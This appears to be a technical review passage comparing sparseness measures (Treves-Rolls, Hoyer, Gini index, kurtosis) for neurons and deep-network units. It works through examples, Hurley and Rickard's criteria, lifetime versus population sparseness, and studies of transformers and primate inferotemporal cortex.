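Treves-Rolls and Hoyer look like independent measures, but both depend on the responses only through Hoyer's ratio of sum to length. Call the ratio R. Squaring it and dividing by n gives (Σrᵢ)²/(nΣrᵢ²), which is a. Substituting R²/n for a in the formula for S gives

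S = (n − R²) / (n − 1)

H = (√n − R) / (√n − 1)

R is 1 when only one response is above zero and √n when all responses are equal. For a fixed n, both scores fall as R rises, so they rank any set of units in the same order.

However, their values differ. Dividing S by H gives (√n + R)/(√n + 1), which is never below 1. Both scores are 1 for a unit like B, while S approaches twice H for a unit whose responses are almost uniform, such as E (S = 0.07, H = 0.04).

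Both measures are also disguised versions of the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. The mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so

a = 1 / (1 + CV²)

Unit A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so its CV is 3 and a is 1/10, as before. A higher CV gives a lower a, and so a higher score on both measures. *A Unified Theory of Response Sparsity and Variability for Energy-Efficient Neural Coding* builds on a relation of this kind to argue that irregular and sparse firing in cortical neurons, which researchers had seen as conflicting, are intrinsically correlated or equivalent.

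Reporting both Treves-Rolls and Hoyer for individual units therefore provides no independent check. Averages over several units can disagree, though, because the relation between the two scores is curved. For example, one layer might consist of B and E, and another of two units that each give a response of 10 for 30 images and 0 for the other 70. The first layer is slightly sparser by mean Hoyer score (0.52 against 0.50), but the second is clearly sparser by mean Treves-Rolls score (0.71 against 0.53). So two papers that compare the same layers can reach opposite conclusions, even though the two measures rank individual units the same way.

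### Where the Gini index disagrees

The Gini index is not a function of R, so it can rank individual units differently from measures that are. For example, given ten inputs, a "peak" unit might respond with 9 to one input and 1 to each of the other nine, while a "half-silent" unit responds with 1 to five inputs and 0 to the other five.

| Unit | Responses | Treves-Rolls (S) | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
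| Peak | 9 once, 1 nine times | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Half-silent | 1 five times, 0 five times | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The Hoyer and Treves-Rolls measures use squared responses. If a unit has one response of 9 and nine responses of 1, the peak supplies half of the total activation (9 of 18) but 90% of the sum of squares (81 of 90), so it largely determines the score. The Gini index uses unsquared responses, so the nine weak ones still make up half of the total and lower the score. The Gini index therefore rewards a high peak less than Hoyer's measure does, and rewards silence more.

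The height of the peak determines which effect dominates. The two units tie on Hoyer and Treves-Rolls at a height of 6, and on Gini at 13.5. The measures disagree only between these heights. Below 6, the half-silent unit is sparser on all three measures, and above 13.5, the peak unit is.

Hoyer and Gini can disagree in this way only when the two units' Lorenz curves cross. Here, the weakest half of the inputs supplies 28% of the peak unit's activation and none of the half-silent unit's, while the single strongest input supplies 50% and 20% respectively. The peak unit's curve therefore starts above the half-silent unit's and ends below it. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) shows that both measures are Schur-convex, so if one unit's curve lies below another's all the way along, the first unit scores as sparser on both.

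The curves are likely to cross when the networks being compared use different activation functions. A unit with a smooth function such as GELU may never be quite silent but occasionally respond very strongly, like the peak unit. A ReLU unit may be silent half the time and respond moderately otherwise. The first network could then have the higher Hoyer score and the second the higher Gini score.

Exact zeros also limit how well the Gini index separates ReLU units. If a share z of the responses is zero, G = z + (1 − z) × (the Gini index of the remaining responses), so G cannot be lower than z. The AlexNet unit with 83% zeros that Gale and colleagues examined must score at least 0.83, even if its nonzero responses are all equal. The same unit could score slightly below 0.6 on Hoyer, which leaves more room to distinguish it from units with a few dominant responses.

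### The six criteria of Hurley and Rickard

One way to choose a sparseness measure is to test each formula against a list of properties that any good measure should have. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) did this for fifteen measures used in signal processing, using six criteria. Four of the criteria came from the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 paper on unequal incomes.

1. Robin Hood: taking from a large value and giving to a smaller one lowers the score, provided that the two don't change places.
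2. Scaling: multiplying every value by the same number changes nothing.
3. Rising tide: adding the same amount to every value lowers the score.
4. Cloning: adding an exact copy of the whole list changes nothing.
5. Bill Gates: once one value is large enough, making it larger still raises the score.
6. Babies: adding zeros raises the score.

Hurley and Rickard illustrate each criterion with a short vector. The table gives the scores before and after each change.

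| Criterion | Change | Treves-Rolls (S) | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | [0, 1, 3, 5] → [0, 2, 3, 4] | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.36 |
| Scaling | [0, 1, 3, 5] → [0, 2, 6, 10] | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| Rising tide | [1, 3, 5] → [1.5, 3.5, 5.5] | 0.34 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.22 | 0.30 → 0.25 |
| Cloning | [0, 1, 3, 5] → [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.37 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
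| Bill Gates | [0, 1, 3, 5] → [0, 1, 3, 20] | 0.56 → 0.87 | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Babies | [0, 1, 3, 5] → [0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5] | 0.56 → 0.74 | 0.48 → 0.64 | 0.47 → 0.65 |

The cloned vector used here repeats every element, giving [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5]. The paper prints [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5], which omits the second 3 and the second 5, and even Gini would fail the cloning test with that vector. The paper's summary of these examples also reverses the rising-tide inequality. Neither error affects the result for Hoyer or Gini.

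Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six criteria. Hoyer failed only cloning, a criterion that Hurley and Rickard concede is arguable for some applications. A plain count of zeros, perhaps the most obvious way to measure sparseness, met only scaling and babies. Treves-Rolls was not among the fifteen, but it follows from its formula that it behaves as Hoyer does at any fixed length and also fails cloning.

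Gini meets all six criteria and Hoyer meets five, but the criteria overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood and scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that adding cloning implies babies. Rising tide also follows from Robin Hood and scaling, because adding a constant to every value and then scaling the list back to its old total moves every value towards the mean, which is equivalent to a series of Robin Hood transfers. That leaves Robin Hood, scaling and cloning as independent criteria, and Hoyer meets the first two.

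Hoyer's one failure comes entirely from the stretching that makes its top score exactly 1. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of measures for deciding how many weights to remove from a network, and proves that the family meets all six criteria. Its simplest member is 1 − √a, which is Hoyer without the stretching. The unstretched 1 − a rises and falls with 1 − √a, so it passes as well. Conversely, the version of the Gini index used by Pastor and colleagues has n + 1 in place of n in the denominator, and it fails cloning.

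No measure that satisfies both Robin Hood and cloning can give 1 to every list with a single non-zero value. A measure that did so would give 1 to [0, 1] and therefore to its clone [0, 0, 1, 1]. It would also give 1 to [0, 0, 0, 1], but Robin Hood requires that list to score higher than [0, 0, 1, 1].

### Do the criteria suit a unit's responses?

Hurley and Rickard intended their criteria for signals, where sparseness means that a few numbers carry most of the energy. Whether the same criteria are desirable for a unit depends on what the researcher wants to know.

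The measures' invariance to scaling is the easiest to accept. In a ReLU network, you can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing what the network computes, so the absolute size of its activations means little. But a unit whose activation never exceeds 0.001 can get the same score as unit A, and all three measures are 0/0 for a unit that never responds.

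A similar argument counts against rising tide. Adding 5 to a unit's output makes no difference to a plain feed-forward network if the biases of the next layer change to compensate. On this view, E and A are equally useful to the layers above them, and the criterion penalises E for an irrelevant difference. Laboratories that subtract the minimum response have in effect rejected rising tide, because adding a constant no longer changes their scores. For someone interested in energy use, or in the memory models that Rolls and Tovee had in mind, the constant extra activity is a disadvantage and the criterion is right.

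The Robin Hood criterion suits measuring whether a unit responds to few inputs, but conflicts with measuring whether it responds to all the inputs with the label. Spreading B's single response evenly over the ten images of class 1 gives a scaled-down A. Any measure that meets the Robin Hood and scaling criteria must therefore rate B as sparser than A, even though only A detects the whole class.

All three scores are sensitive to outliers. If one of A's ten responses were 100 instead of 10, A would still respond to the same ten images, but its Hoyer score would rise from 0.76 to 0.91, its Treves-Rolls score from 0.91 to 0.98 and its Gini index from 0.90 to 0.94. Kurtosis, another label-free measure, is much more sensitive to outliers.

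Cloning deserves more weight for units than Hurley and Rickard give it, because the number of test inputs varies widely between experiments. Consider a unit that responds with 10 to a tenth of its inputs and 0 to the rest. With 10, 100 and 10,000 inputs, its Hoyer score is 1.00, 0.76 and 0.69, and its stretched Treves-Rolls score is 1.00, 0.91 and 0.90. Its Gini index is 0.90 each time. *Topological Reorganization of Odor Representations in the Olfactory Bulb* describes the stretched Treves-Rolls score as independent of the number of responses, but strictly, only a and 1 − a are.

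The problem shrinks as the test set grows. When Hurley and Rickard drew larger and larger samples from a Poisson distribution, both Hoyer and Gini settled to stable values. It is therefore safe to use any of the three measures to compare a network tested on 50,000 images with one tested on a million, provided the images are of the same kind, but not to compare a network with a neuron tested on 20. The number of inputs can also vary between cells within one experiment. The R function *lifetime_sparseness*, which is used to analyse responses to odours, by default gives no score to a cell tested on fewer than three quarters of the odours.

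Babies is the most awkward criterion, because it ties a unit's score to the experimenter's choice of inputs. Adding 900 images that A ignores raises its Treves-Rolls score from 0.91 to 0.99 and its Hoyer score from 0.76 to 0.93, with no change in the unit. B's Hoyer score is already 1 and stays there, an exception not noted in Hurley and Rickard's table. The effect can be large in practice. For Rolls and Tovee's neurons, with the spontaneous rate subtracted, average sparseness on Vinje and Gallant's scale was 0.68 over all 68 pictures but only 0.42 over the 23 faces.

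## Kurtosis and the weight of rare strong responses

Excess kurtosis needs no class labels either, but it uses fourth powers where Treves-Rolls and Hoyer use squares. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, compute it for n responses with mean r̄ as

K = [Σ(rᵢ − r̄)⁴/n] / [Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²/n]² − 3

Before the subtraction, the ratio is 3 for a normal distribution, so a unit with normally distributed responses has a K of 0. Some papers leave out the subtraction and still call the result kurtosis, which makes their scores 3 higher. That difference matters much more for a score of 1 than for a score of 95.

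To compute kurtosis, we measure each response's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raise it to the fourth power, average over all inputs and subtract 3. A response one standard deviation from the mean adds 1 to the sum, one at three standard deviations adds 81, and one at ten adds 10,000. Unit A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so its responses to the ten active images lie three standard deviations above the mean and its responses to the other 90 lie a third of a standard deviation below it. The ten active images contribute 810 to a total of 811. For unit B, a single image with a response 9.95 standard deviations above the mean contributes 9,801, and the other 99 images together contribute 0.01.

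### The score of an on/off unit

Suppose a unit is on for a fraction p of inputs and off for the rest. K doesn't change if every response is multiplied by the same positive number, so "on" can be 1 and "off" 0. The mean is then p and the variance is p(1 − p). The average fourth power of the distance from the mean is

p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴ = p(1 − p)[1 − 3p(1 − p)]

Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

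K = (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

For an on/off unit that is on for a fraction p of inputs, excess kurtosis is 95 at p = 0.01, 5.1 at 0.1, 0.25 at 0.2 and −2 at 0.5, the lowest value possible for any unit. It passes through 0 at p = 0.21, so zero has no special meaning for such a unit. The scale is also very uneven, since going from half of the inputs to a tenth adds about 7 points, while going from a tenth to a hundredth adds 90. Hurley and Rickard saw the same pattern in a related measure when they filled lists with zeros and ones. The score hardly changed until nearly every entry was zero, then rose sharply. They considered this a drawback for training a system towards sparseness, because early progress barely changes the score.

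| Unit | Excess kurtosis | Treves-Rolls (S) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 | 0.91 |
| B | 95 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| D | 5.1 | 0.91 |
| E | 5.1 | 0.07 |
| Staircase | −1.2 | 0.22 |

Apart from E, the units rank in the same order on both measures, but the distances between them are very different. B is barely ahead of A on Treves-Rolls but nineteen times higher on kurtosis. The mean kurtosis of a layer may therefore mostly reflect a handful of units like B, so the median is a safer summary.

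### The number of inputs sets the ceiling

K is highest when only one input activates the unit. Then p = 1/n, and the formula becomes

K_max = n − 5 + 1/(n − 1)

The maximum kurtosis is 15 with 20 inputs, 95 with 100, and 49,995 with the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. A kurtosis of 90 is therefore close to the maximum with 100 inputs but far below it with 50,000.

This doesn't affect unit A, because kurtosis is the same for a list and for two copies of it. A has a kurtosis of 5.1 on a test set of any size in which a tenth of the images belong to class 1. The problem arises with units that respond rarely. A unit that is on for one input in 1,000 has a long-run kurtosis of 995, but in most random samples of 100 inputs it is never on, so its kurtosis is undefined (0/0). In the remaining samples, its kurtosis is at most 95.

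Lehky and colleagues checked this on their recordings by drawing random subsets of between 4 and 800 images, 10,000 times for each size. The average kurtosis of a neuron rose as the subsets grew, which they attributed to small samples missing the rare large responses. A researcher comparing a network tested on a million images with a neuron tested on 100 should first draw many subsets of 100 from the million.

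Kurtosis values computed from the same number of inputs aren't comparable if the mix of inputs differs. When Lehky and colleagues added 100 responses from each neuron's most effective quarter of images to its original 806, mean kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47. Adding responses from the least effective quarter instead raised it slightly, to 3.65. The added strong responses made the neurons look less selective because such responses were no longer so rare.

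### Silence on a few inputs counts as selectivity

The formula for on/off units gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a unit that is on for 90% of inputs and silent for 10% scores 5.1, the same as A. This happens because kurtosis raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power, which removes its sign, so an unusually weak response counts as much as an equally unusual strong one. A rare drop may well be the signal for some neurons, but readers usually take "high kurtosis" to mean that a unit is quiet most of the time.

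Skewness distinguishes these cases because it uses third powers, which keep the sign. It is 2.67 for A and −2.67 for the unit that is silent on 10% of inputs. For on/off units, K is the squared skewness minus 2, so skewness determines kurtosis and also gives the direction. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses skewness to measure lifetime sparseness in macaque visual cortex. It compares each neuron's skewness over 75 recorded images with the skewness that a model of the neuron predicts over 1.2 million ImageNet images. The correlation was 0.54 across 443 neurons in V1 and 0.66 across 205 in V4. That is decent agreement for so few recorded images, but some neurons must have changed rank considerably.

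### A constant floor makes no difference

E ties with A because the kurtosis formula subtracts the mean first, which removes E's floor of 5. Lehky and colleagues point out that subtracting the same constant from all of a neuron's responses cannot change its kurtosis. For neuroscientists this is an advantage over the Treves-Rolls measure, which changes a great deal when the spontaneous firing rate is subtracted. The drawback, as with d-prime, is that a tiny rise above the floor can score as high as a large one.

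Hurley and Rickard appear to prove the opposite. They list kurtosis among the measures that satisfy rising tide, the criterion that adding a constant should lower the score. But the formula they analyse does not subtract the mean:

κ₄ = Σrᵢ⁴ / (Σrᵢ²)²

For an on/off unit, κ₄ is 1 divided by the number of active inputs. A and D both score 0.10, E scores 0.015, and the unit that is silent on 10% of 100 inputs scores 0.011. All four have the same excess kurtosis, but only A and D have the same κ₄, because their responses are the same numbers in a different order. Hurley and Rickard's proof is correct for κ₄ but doesn't carry over to the kurtosis that neuroscientists use. Their finding that κ₄ fails cloning doesn't carry over either, because that failure comes from the missing factor of n. They also count κ₄ among the three measures that converge in large samples, but without the factor of n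 it converges to zero for any distribution whose fourth moment is finite.

Excess kurtosis does worse than κ₄ on the Robin Hood criterion. When [0, 1, 3, 5] becomes [0, 2, 3, 4], κ₄ falls from 0.58 to 0.42, as the criterion requires, while excess kurtosis rises from −1.43 to −1.15.

### One outlier can decide the score

Kurtosis is far more sensitive to outliers than the Treves-Rolls, Hoyer and Gini scores. If one of A's ten responses were 100 instead of 10, its kurtosis would rise from 5.1 to 80, close to B's 95.

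An outlier can also make an unselective unit look selective. If a unit's responses to 999 inputs are normally distributed, K is about 0. Adding one input with a response ten standard deviations above the mean raises K to 7.7, which is higher than A's score. That input might be a corrupted image or the first token of a text, and you couldn't tell from the score. A high kurtosis is worth checking before drawing conclusions from it, by recomputing it without the top few inputs and looking at those inputs.

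Even without outliers, kurtosis is an imperfect measure of how often very strong responses occur, because it depends on the shape of the whole distribution. Lehky and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate curve to the strongest 10% of each neuron's responses.

### Kurtosis in sparse coding

Many of these properties are harmless in the setting where kurtosis became popular. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994), Field proposed high kurtosis as the signature of a sparse code, which describes each image with a few active elements out of many. Field measured the outputs of model visual codes on 55 natural scenes and found that kurtosis peaked when each element covered the same range of spatial detail as cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

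Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), trained a system to represent natural scenes with a sparse code. The system rebuilt 16 × 16-pixel patches of the scenes as weighted sums of 192 small image patterns, with a penalty for spreading the weights over many patterns. After training on about 400,000 patches, most patterns had become short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the preferred stimuli of cells in the primary visual cortex. The kurtosis of the weights was 20, compared with 7.0 for random patterns.

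Olshausen and Field tried the penalties log(1 + x²), |x| and −exp(−x²) rather than optimising kurtosis. All three grow far more slowly than a fourth power for large weights, and all gave similar patterns. Olshausen and Field attribute the positive kurtosis of 7.0 for random patterns to the penalty, which pushes most weights towards zero whatever the patterns are. The improvement from learning is therefore the rise from 7.0 to 20, and a score of 7 would not have been evidence of learning.

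In *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, Bell and Sejnowski obtained localised, oriented filters by pursuing a different goal, maximising the information carried by the outputs. Such methods can be expected to give similar filters because mixing independent signals brings their distribution closer to normal. The sum of m independent signals with equal variance and the same excess kurtosis K has an excess kurtosis of only K/m. A procedure that separates the independent sources of an image will therefore tend to find outputs with high kurtosis.

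High kurtosis doesn't prove that a filter has found such a source, because variation in contrast can also produce it. Suppose a filter's outputs are normally distributed at any given level of contrast, with a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of image patches and 5 on the remaining, high-contrast 10%. Its excess kurtosis is 13.5 over all patches, even though it is 0 within each group.

### Responses that cannot be negative

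The weights in these models can be positive or negative and cluster around zero, so high kurtosis clearly means that a weight is usually close to zero and occasionally far from it, in either direction. Firing rates and ReLU activations can't be negative, and the neuroscientists Willmore, Mazer and Gallant object that kurtosis doesn't suit such responses.

If a unit's weighted sum is normally distributed around zero, its kurtosis K is 0. After a ReLU sets the negative half to zero, K is 2.4. Lowering the unit's bias by one standard deviation, so that only 16% of inputs activate it, raises K to 20. The weighted sum ranks the inputs in the same order in all three cases. A ReLU unit's kurtosis therefore depends heavily on its threshold, and a value well above zero doesn't indicate an unusual distribution of inputs.

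Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, instead favour kurtosis because it works for both signed and non-negative responses, and AlexNet has both. They showed the network 362 simple shapes and kept only units whose kurtosis fell within the range they had seen in monkey V4 neurons, from 2.9 to 42. An on/off unit has to respond to at least eight or nine of the shapes to stay below the upper limit. Of the 22,096 units, 13% responded to no shape, which leaves their kurtosis undefined (0/0), and 7% responded to exactly one, which gives the maximum of about 357. Kurtosis worked here as a filter for removing nearly silent units. The objection to kurtosis has more force when someone uses it to rank the remaining units.

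### Kurtosis in transformers

Researchers who study transformers, the networks behind current language models, mostly apply kurtosis to signed numbers, so this objection matters less. Confusion more often comes from which numbers they put into the formula.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses kurtosis over inputs to study what distinguishes "universal" neurons, which fire on the same tokens as some neuron in each of four other models trained from different random starting points. For each neuron, the paper computes the mean, skewness and kurtosis of the weighted sum before the nonlinear function, over 100 million tokens. In one medium-sized GPT-2 model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met the criterion for universality. These had very high skewness and kurtosis, while the others typically had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, which is the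 value for a normal distribution when 3 is not subtracted. A universal neuron's weighted sum is usually negative and occasionally very positive.

Gurnee and colleagues expected high kurtosis in neurons that respond to one specific feature, and reporting skewness alongside kurtosis rules out neurons that are only rarely silent. But neither measure shows whether the tokens that produce the rare strong responses have anything in common. Gurnee and colleagues needed labels to check that, such as whether a token contains a digit, and several hundred automated tests. Their criterion for universality relies on correlation, which may also explain part of the link between universality and kurtosis. A few tokens far above the mean can dominate a correlation, so two high-kurtosis neurons that share their strongest tokens may correlate well even if their other responses have little in common.

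The same paper also uses a second kurtosis, computed over the vocabulary from a neuron's direct effects on the model's score for each possible next token. These effects are estimated from the neuron's output weights, without running any text. High kurtosis means that the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. If the skewness is positive, it promotes those tokens, as one neuron does for numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. If the skewness is negative, it suppresses them. Promoting neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but suppressing neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. A neuron can score high on this kurtosis and low on the first, because this one describes the neuron's effects and the first describes what activates it.

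In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) measured kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's residual stream vector. The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer carries for each token and that every layer reads from and adds to. In theory its coordinates should have no special role, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match and get the same model. Each feature would then point in a random direction, and the coordinates of one token's vector would look like draws from a normal distribution, with a kurtosis of 3 (an excess kurtosis of 0). In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, the average kurtosis over many tokens was far above 3. After a random rotation it was almost exactly 3, because every new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones.

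Kurtosis above 3 shows that some coordinates are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not show that none are, because it could also arise if the features themselves were normally distributed. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the special coordinates come from Adam, the usual training algorithm, but did not consider this settled. Adam rescales the update of each weight separately and so treats the coordinates as special. A later experiment on a 12-million-parameter model supports their suspicion, since the special coordinates disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

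High kurtosis across the coordinates of a token's vector does not show that any coordinate is selective. If one coordinate had the value 20 for every token and the others stayed small, each token's vector would have very high kurtosis, even though that coordinate responded equally to every token. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues look for neurons whose activations are far larger than average for their layer, because such neurons make it harder to store a model's numbers in fewer bits. They reduce each neuron's activations to a single overall size and take the kurtosis of those sizes across neurons, which removes all information about which inputs activated which neurons.

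Dora, Bohte and Pennartz (2021), in *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding*, computed excess kurtosis both over images and over neurons in one network, a layered model of the visual cortex with ReLU units. Kurtosis over images, which they call selectivity, rose steadily from the lowest layer to the highest. Whether kurtosis over neurons, which they call sparseness, also rose depended on how strongly the training penalised activity.

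## One unit over many inputs, or many units on one input

Treves-Rolls, Hoyer, Gini and kurtosis can be computed on any list of numbers, including a column or a row of the response matrix. They measure lifetime sparseness when computed on a column and population sparseness when computed on a row. Population sparseness is how unevenly the responses to one input are spread over many units, so n is the number of units in that case.

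Lifetime and population sparseness can differ sharply, even for the five example units. E responds to every image, so its lifetime Treves-Rolls score is 0.07, the lowest of the five. Yet for 72 of the 100 images, E is the only unit that responds, which gives each of those images the maximum population sparseness of 1. Population sparseness averages 0.91 over the 100 images, while lifetime sparseness averages 0.74 over the five units.

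### Two tables that pull them apart

Suppose 100 units are tested on 100 images, and every unit has an activation of 10 for the same image and 0 for the other 99. Each unit then has the highest possible lifetime sparseness, which is 1 on the Treves-Rolls measure and 95 on kurtosis. But the one image they respond to activates all the units equally, so its Treves-Rolls population sparseness is 0.

The other 99 rows contain only zeros, so their population sparseness is 0/0, and researchers handle such rows differently. Berkes, White and Fiser (*No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*) discard moments when no recorded neuron is active, which would make the table's average population sparseness 0. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* gives a silent row a score of 1, which would raise the average to 0.99.

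Lehky and colleagues describe the opposite case. Of 100 neurons, 99 fire at 10 spikes per second to every stimulus and one fires at 100 to every stimulus. No neuron distinguishes between stimuli, so lifetime sparseness is 0 on Treves-Rolls, Hoyer and Gini. But the responses to each stimulus include one extreme value, so population kurtosis is 95, the highest possible for 100 units. The same responses score 0.41 on Treves-Rolls, 0.25 on Hoyer and only 0.08 on Gini, because the 99 weaker neurons still produce 91% of the activity.

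The two kinds of sparseness must agree, apart from sampling error, if the units are statistically independent and all have the same distribution of responses. A row is then a random sample from the same distribution as a column, and neuroscientists call such a system ergodic. Berkes and colleagues say that independence is enough to make the averages identical, while Lehky and colleagues instead require identical distributions. These tables show that neither condition is enough by itself. The units that share one image have identical distributions but respond in unison, while the 100 constant neurons are independent (trivially, since none varies) but have different distributions.

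### Which direction a sparse code needs

Earlier work often used one of these measures in place of the other. Lehky and colleagues give Rolls and Tovee's recordings and Olshausen and Field's models as examples, and credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out the difference.

Willmore and Tolhurst measured lifetime and population sparseness in several biologically inspired codes for natural images. They used three measures of population sparseness: kurtosis, Treves-Rolls and "activity sparseness", the share of units that are inactive at a given moment. The three agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness. Codes made of localised, oriented filters, like those of cells in the primary visual cortex, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. The highest population sparseness came from principal components, which are patterns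 ordered by how much of the variation among images each one captures. One possible reason is that the first few components vary far more than the rest, so their outputs dominate the response to almost every image.

Field's definition of a sparse code concerns the responses of many units to one input. High kurtosis in one filter's outputs over many images describes a single unit, so it doesn't establish that the code is sparse by that definition.

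The close agreement among the three population measures also depends on those particular codes. The 99 constant neurons above show how far kurtosis can differ from Gini on a single row. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) describes a more ordinary case, in which a few units respond strongly and many others respond weakly. Treves-Rolls is then high, but activity sparseness is low because few units are completely inactive. Networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU may well produce such rows.

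Whether lifetime or population sparseness matters depends on the argument for sparseness. Berkes and colleagues connect lifetime sparseness with how much energy coding uses, and population sparseness with the idea that different stimuli should activate small, distinct groups of cells. They measured both in the primary visual cortex of 15 ferrets between eye opening and adulthood. Lifetime sparseness and both of their population measures fell over that period, although sparseness should have increased with visual experience if the cortex were learning a sparse code.

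Zylberberg and DeWeese showed that a sparse-coding model can behave in the same way. When its neurons began with high firing thresholds and strong mutual inhibition, all three measures fell during training, although the model still learned oriented filters. When they began with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, all three rose. The two versions ended at similar levels. A fall in sparseness during learning may therefore mean only that the network started out very sparse. The three measures moved together in both versions, but that doesn't make them interchangeable in other cases.

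### 674 neurons and 806 photographs

The most detailed comparison of the two directions in real neurons comes from Lehky and colleagues, whose single-neuron kurtosis results appeared in the previous section. Their table has a column for each of 674 neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex and a row for each of 806 photographs of objects. Each photograph was shown for 105 milliseconds, typically ten times per neuron. Each entry is the neuron's average firing rate from 71 to 210 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. They kept every neuron they could record reliably, whether or not it seemed selective.

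They computed four measures for each neuron across the photographs and for each photograph across the neurons. They then repeated the population measures after dividing each neuron's responses by its mean rate over all the photographs, to remove differences like the one between the 99 constant neurons and the hundredth. The table gives the medians.

| Measure | Single neurons | Populations | Populations, each neuron divided by its mean |
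|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| Treves-Rolls (S) | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Depth of selectivity | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Entropy of the response distribution | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

Population sparseness was higher on all four measures, before and after the division. (Elsewhere, the paper gives a mean kurtosis of 5.31 for the divided populations, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 7.98, but even 5.31 is above the single-neuron mean of 3.50.)

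Unequal mean rates account for much more of the gap on Treves-Rolls than on kurtosis. Dividing each neuron's responses by its mean rate removed 74% of the gap on Treves-Rolls but only 21% on kurtosis. Lehky and colleagues conclude that differences in mean firing rate matter little. The kurtosis result supports this, but the Treves-Rolls result alone would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The measures probably differ because Treves-Rolls depends only on the standard deviation of a row relative to its mean, and much of that spread came from neurons with different average rates. Kurtosis depends mainly on the few most extreme neurons in the row, which remained extreme after the division.

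The data may be weakened by the fact that the neurons in each row of the table were mostly not recorded at the same time, so the data don't include random fluctuations that the neurons share. In simulations, a correlation of 0.05 between neurons, which Lehky and colleagues considered realistic, lowered population sparseness by 1.8%. A correlation of 0.2 lowered it by 6.7%, which is still far too little to eliminate the difference in kurtosis.

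### Unequal ranges

The rest of the gap comes mostly from differences in how much each neuron's responses vary. The arithmetic is the same as for the filter with varying contrast in the previous section, with neurons in place of image patches. Suppose all neurons have normally distributed responses with the same mean, but a tenth of them have a standard deviation five times that of the rest. Every neuron then has an excess kurtosis of 0, while a typical row has about 13.5. Dividing each neuron's responses by their mean doesn't change the row's kurtosis, because the means are equal, but dividing them by their standard deviation brings it down to 0.

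Lehky and colleagues applied the second division to their recordings, and population kurtosis fell below single-neuron kurtosis. They also found that removing the most selective tenth of the neurons hardly changed population sparseness, while removing the tenth with the widest response ranges lowered it a great deal. High population sparseness in this part of the brain therefore comes largely from a minority of neurons whose firing rates vary much more than those of their neighbours, and doesn't depend on highly selective neurons.

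Population sparseness can depend on whether each neuron's firing rates are divided by a measure of their overall size, and on which measure is used. Berkes and colleagues divide each neuron's rates by their root mean square before computing population sparseness. In a simulation by Lehky and colleagues, different measures of overall size moved population sparseness above or below its original value. Lifetime scores avoid this problem, because a neuron's score stays the same when all its rates are divided by one number.

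Subtracting a baseline also affects lifetime and population kurtosis differently. It leaves a neuron's lifetime kurtosis unchanged, but because each neuron has its own baseline, it changes the shape of every row (the responses of all neurons to one input). If two papers both report kurtosis "with spontaneous activity removed", the subtraction may therefore have made no difference to one result and a substantial difference to the other.

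### Sample size and the result of Franco et al.

Franco and colleagues (2007) had earlier concluded that lifetime and population sparseness were equal in the same part of the monkey brain. According to Lehky and colleagues, the 2007 study used only 44 neurons and 20 images.

The difference can be missed in a small table because both scores depend on the table's size. Lehky and colleagues drew random subsets of neurons as well as the random subsets of images described in the previous section, and population kurtosis rose faster with subset size than single-neuron kurtosis did. The gap was smaller with a few dozen neurons and images, and samples that small also make each estimate less certain. Lehky and colleagues suggest that the earlier study missed a real difference for these two reasons. This explanation seems more likely, since the gap in the larger table appeared in both monkeys and in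 each of three cortical areas.

The curves that Lehky and colleagues fitted to the strongest 10% of responses show why the two scores grow at different speeds. For single neurons, the typical curve reached zero at a finite response, which implies that adding photographs eventually stops producing stronger responses. For populations, the curve fell off exponentially without reaching zero, so adding neurons would keep producing stronger responses to a given photograph. Adding neurons therefore adds more extreme values than adding photographs does, and raises kurtosis more.

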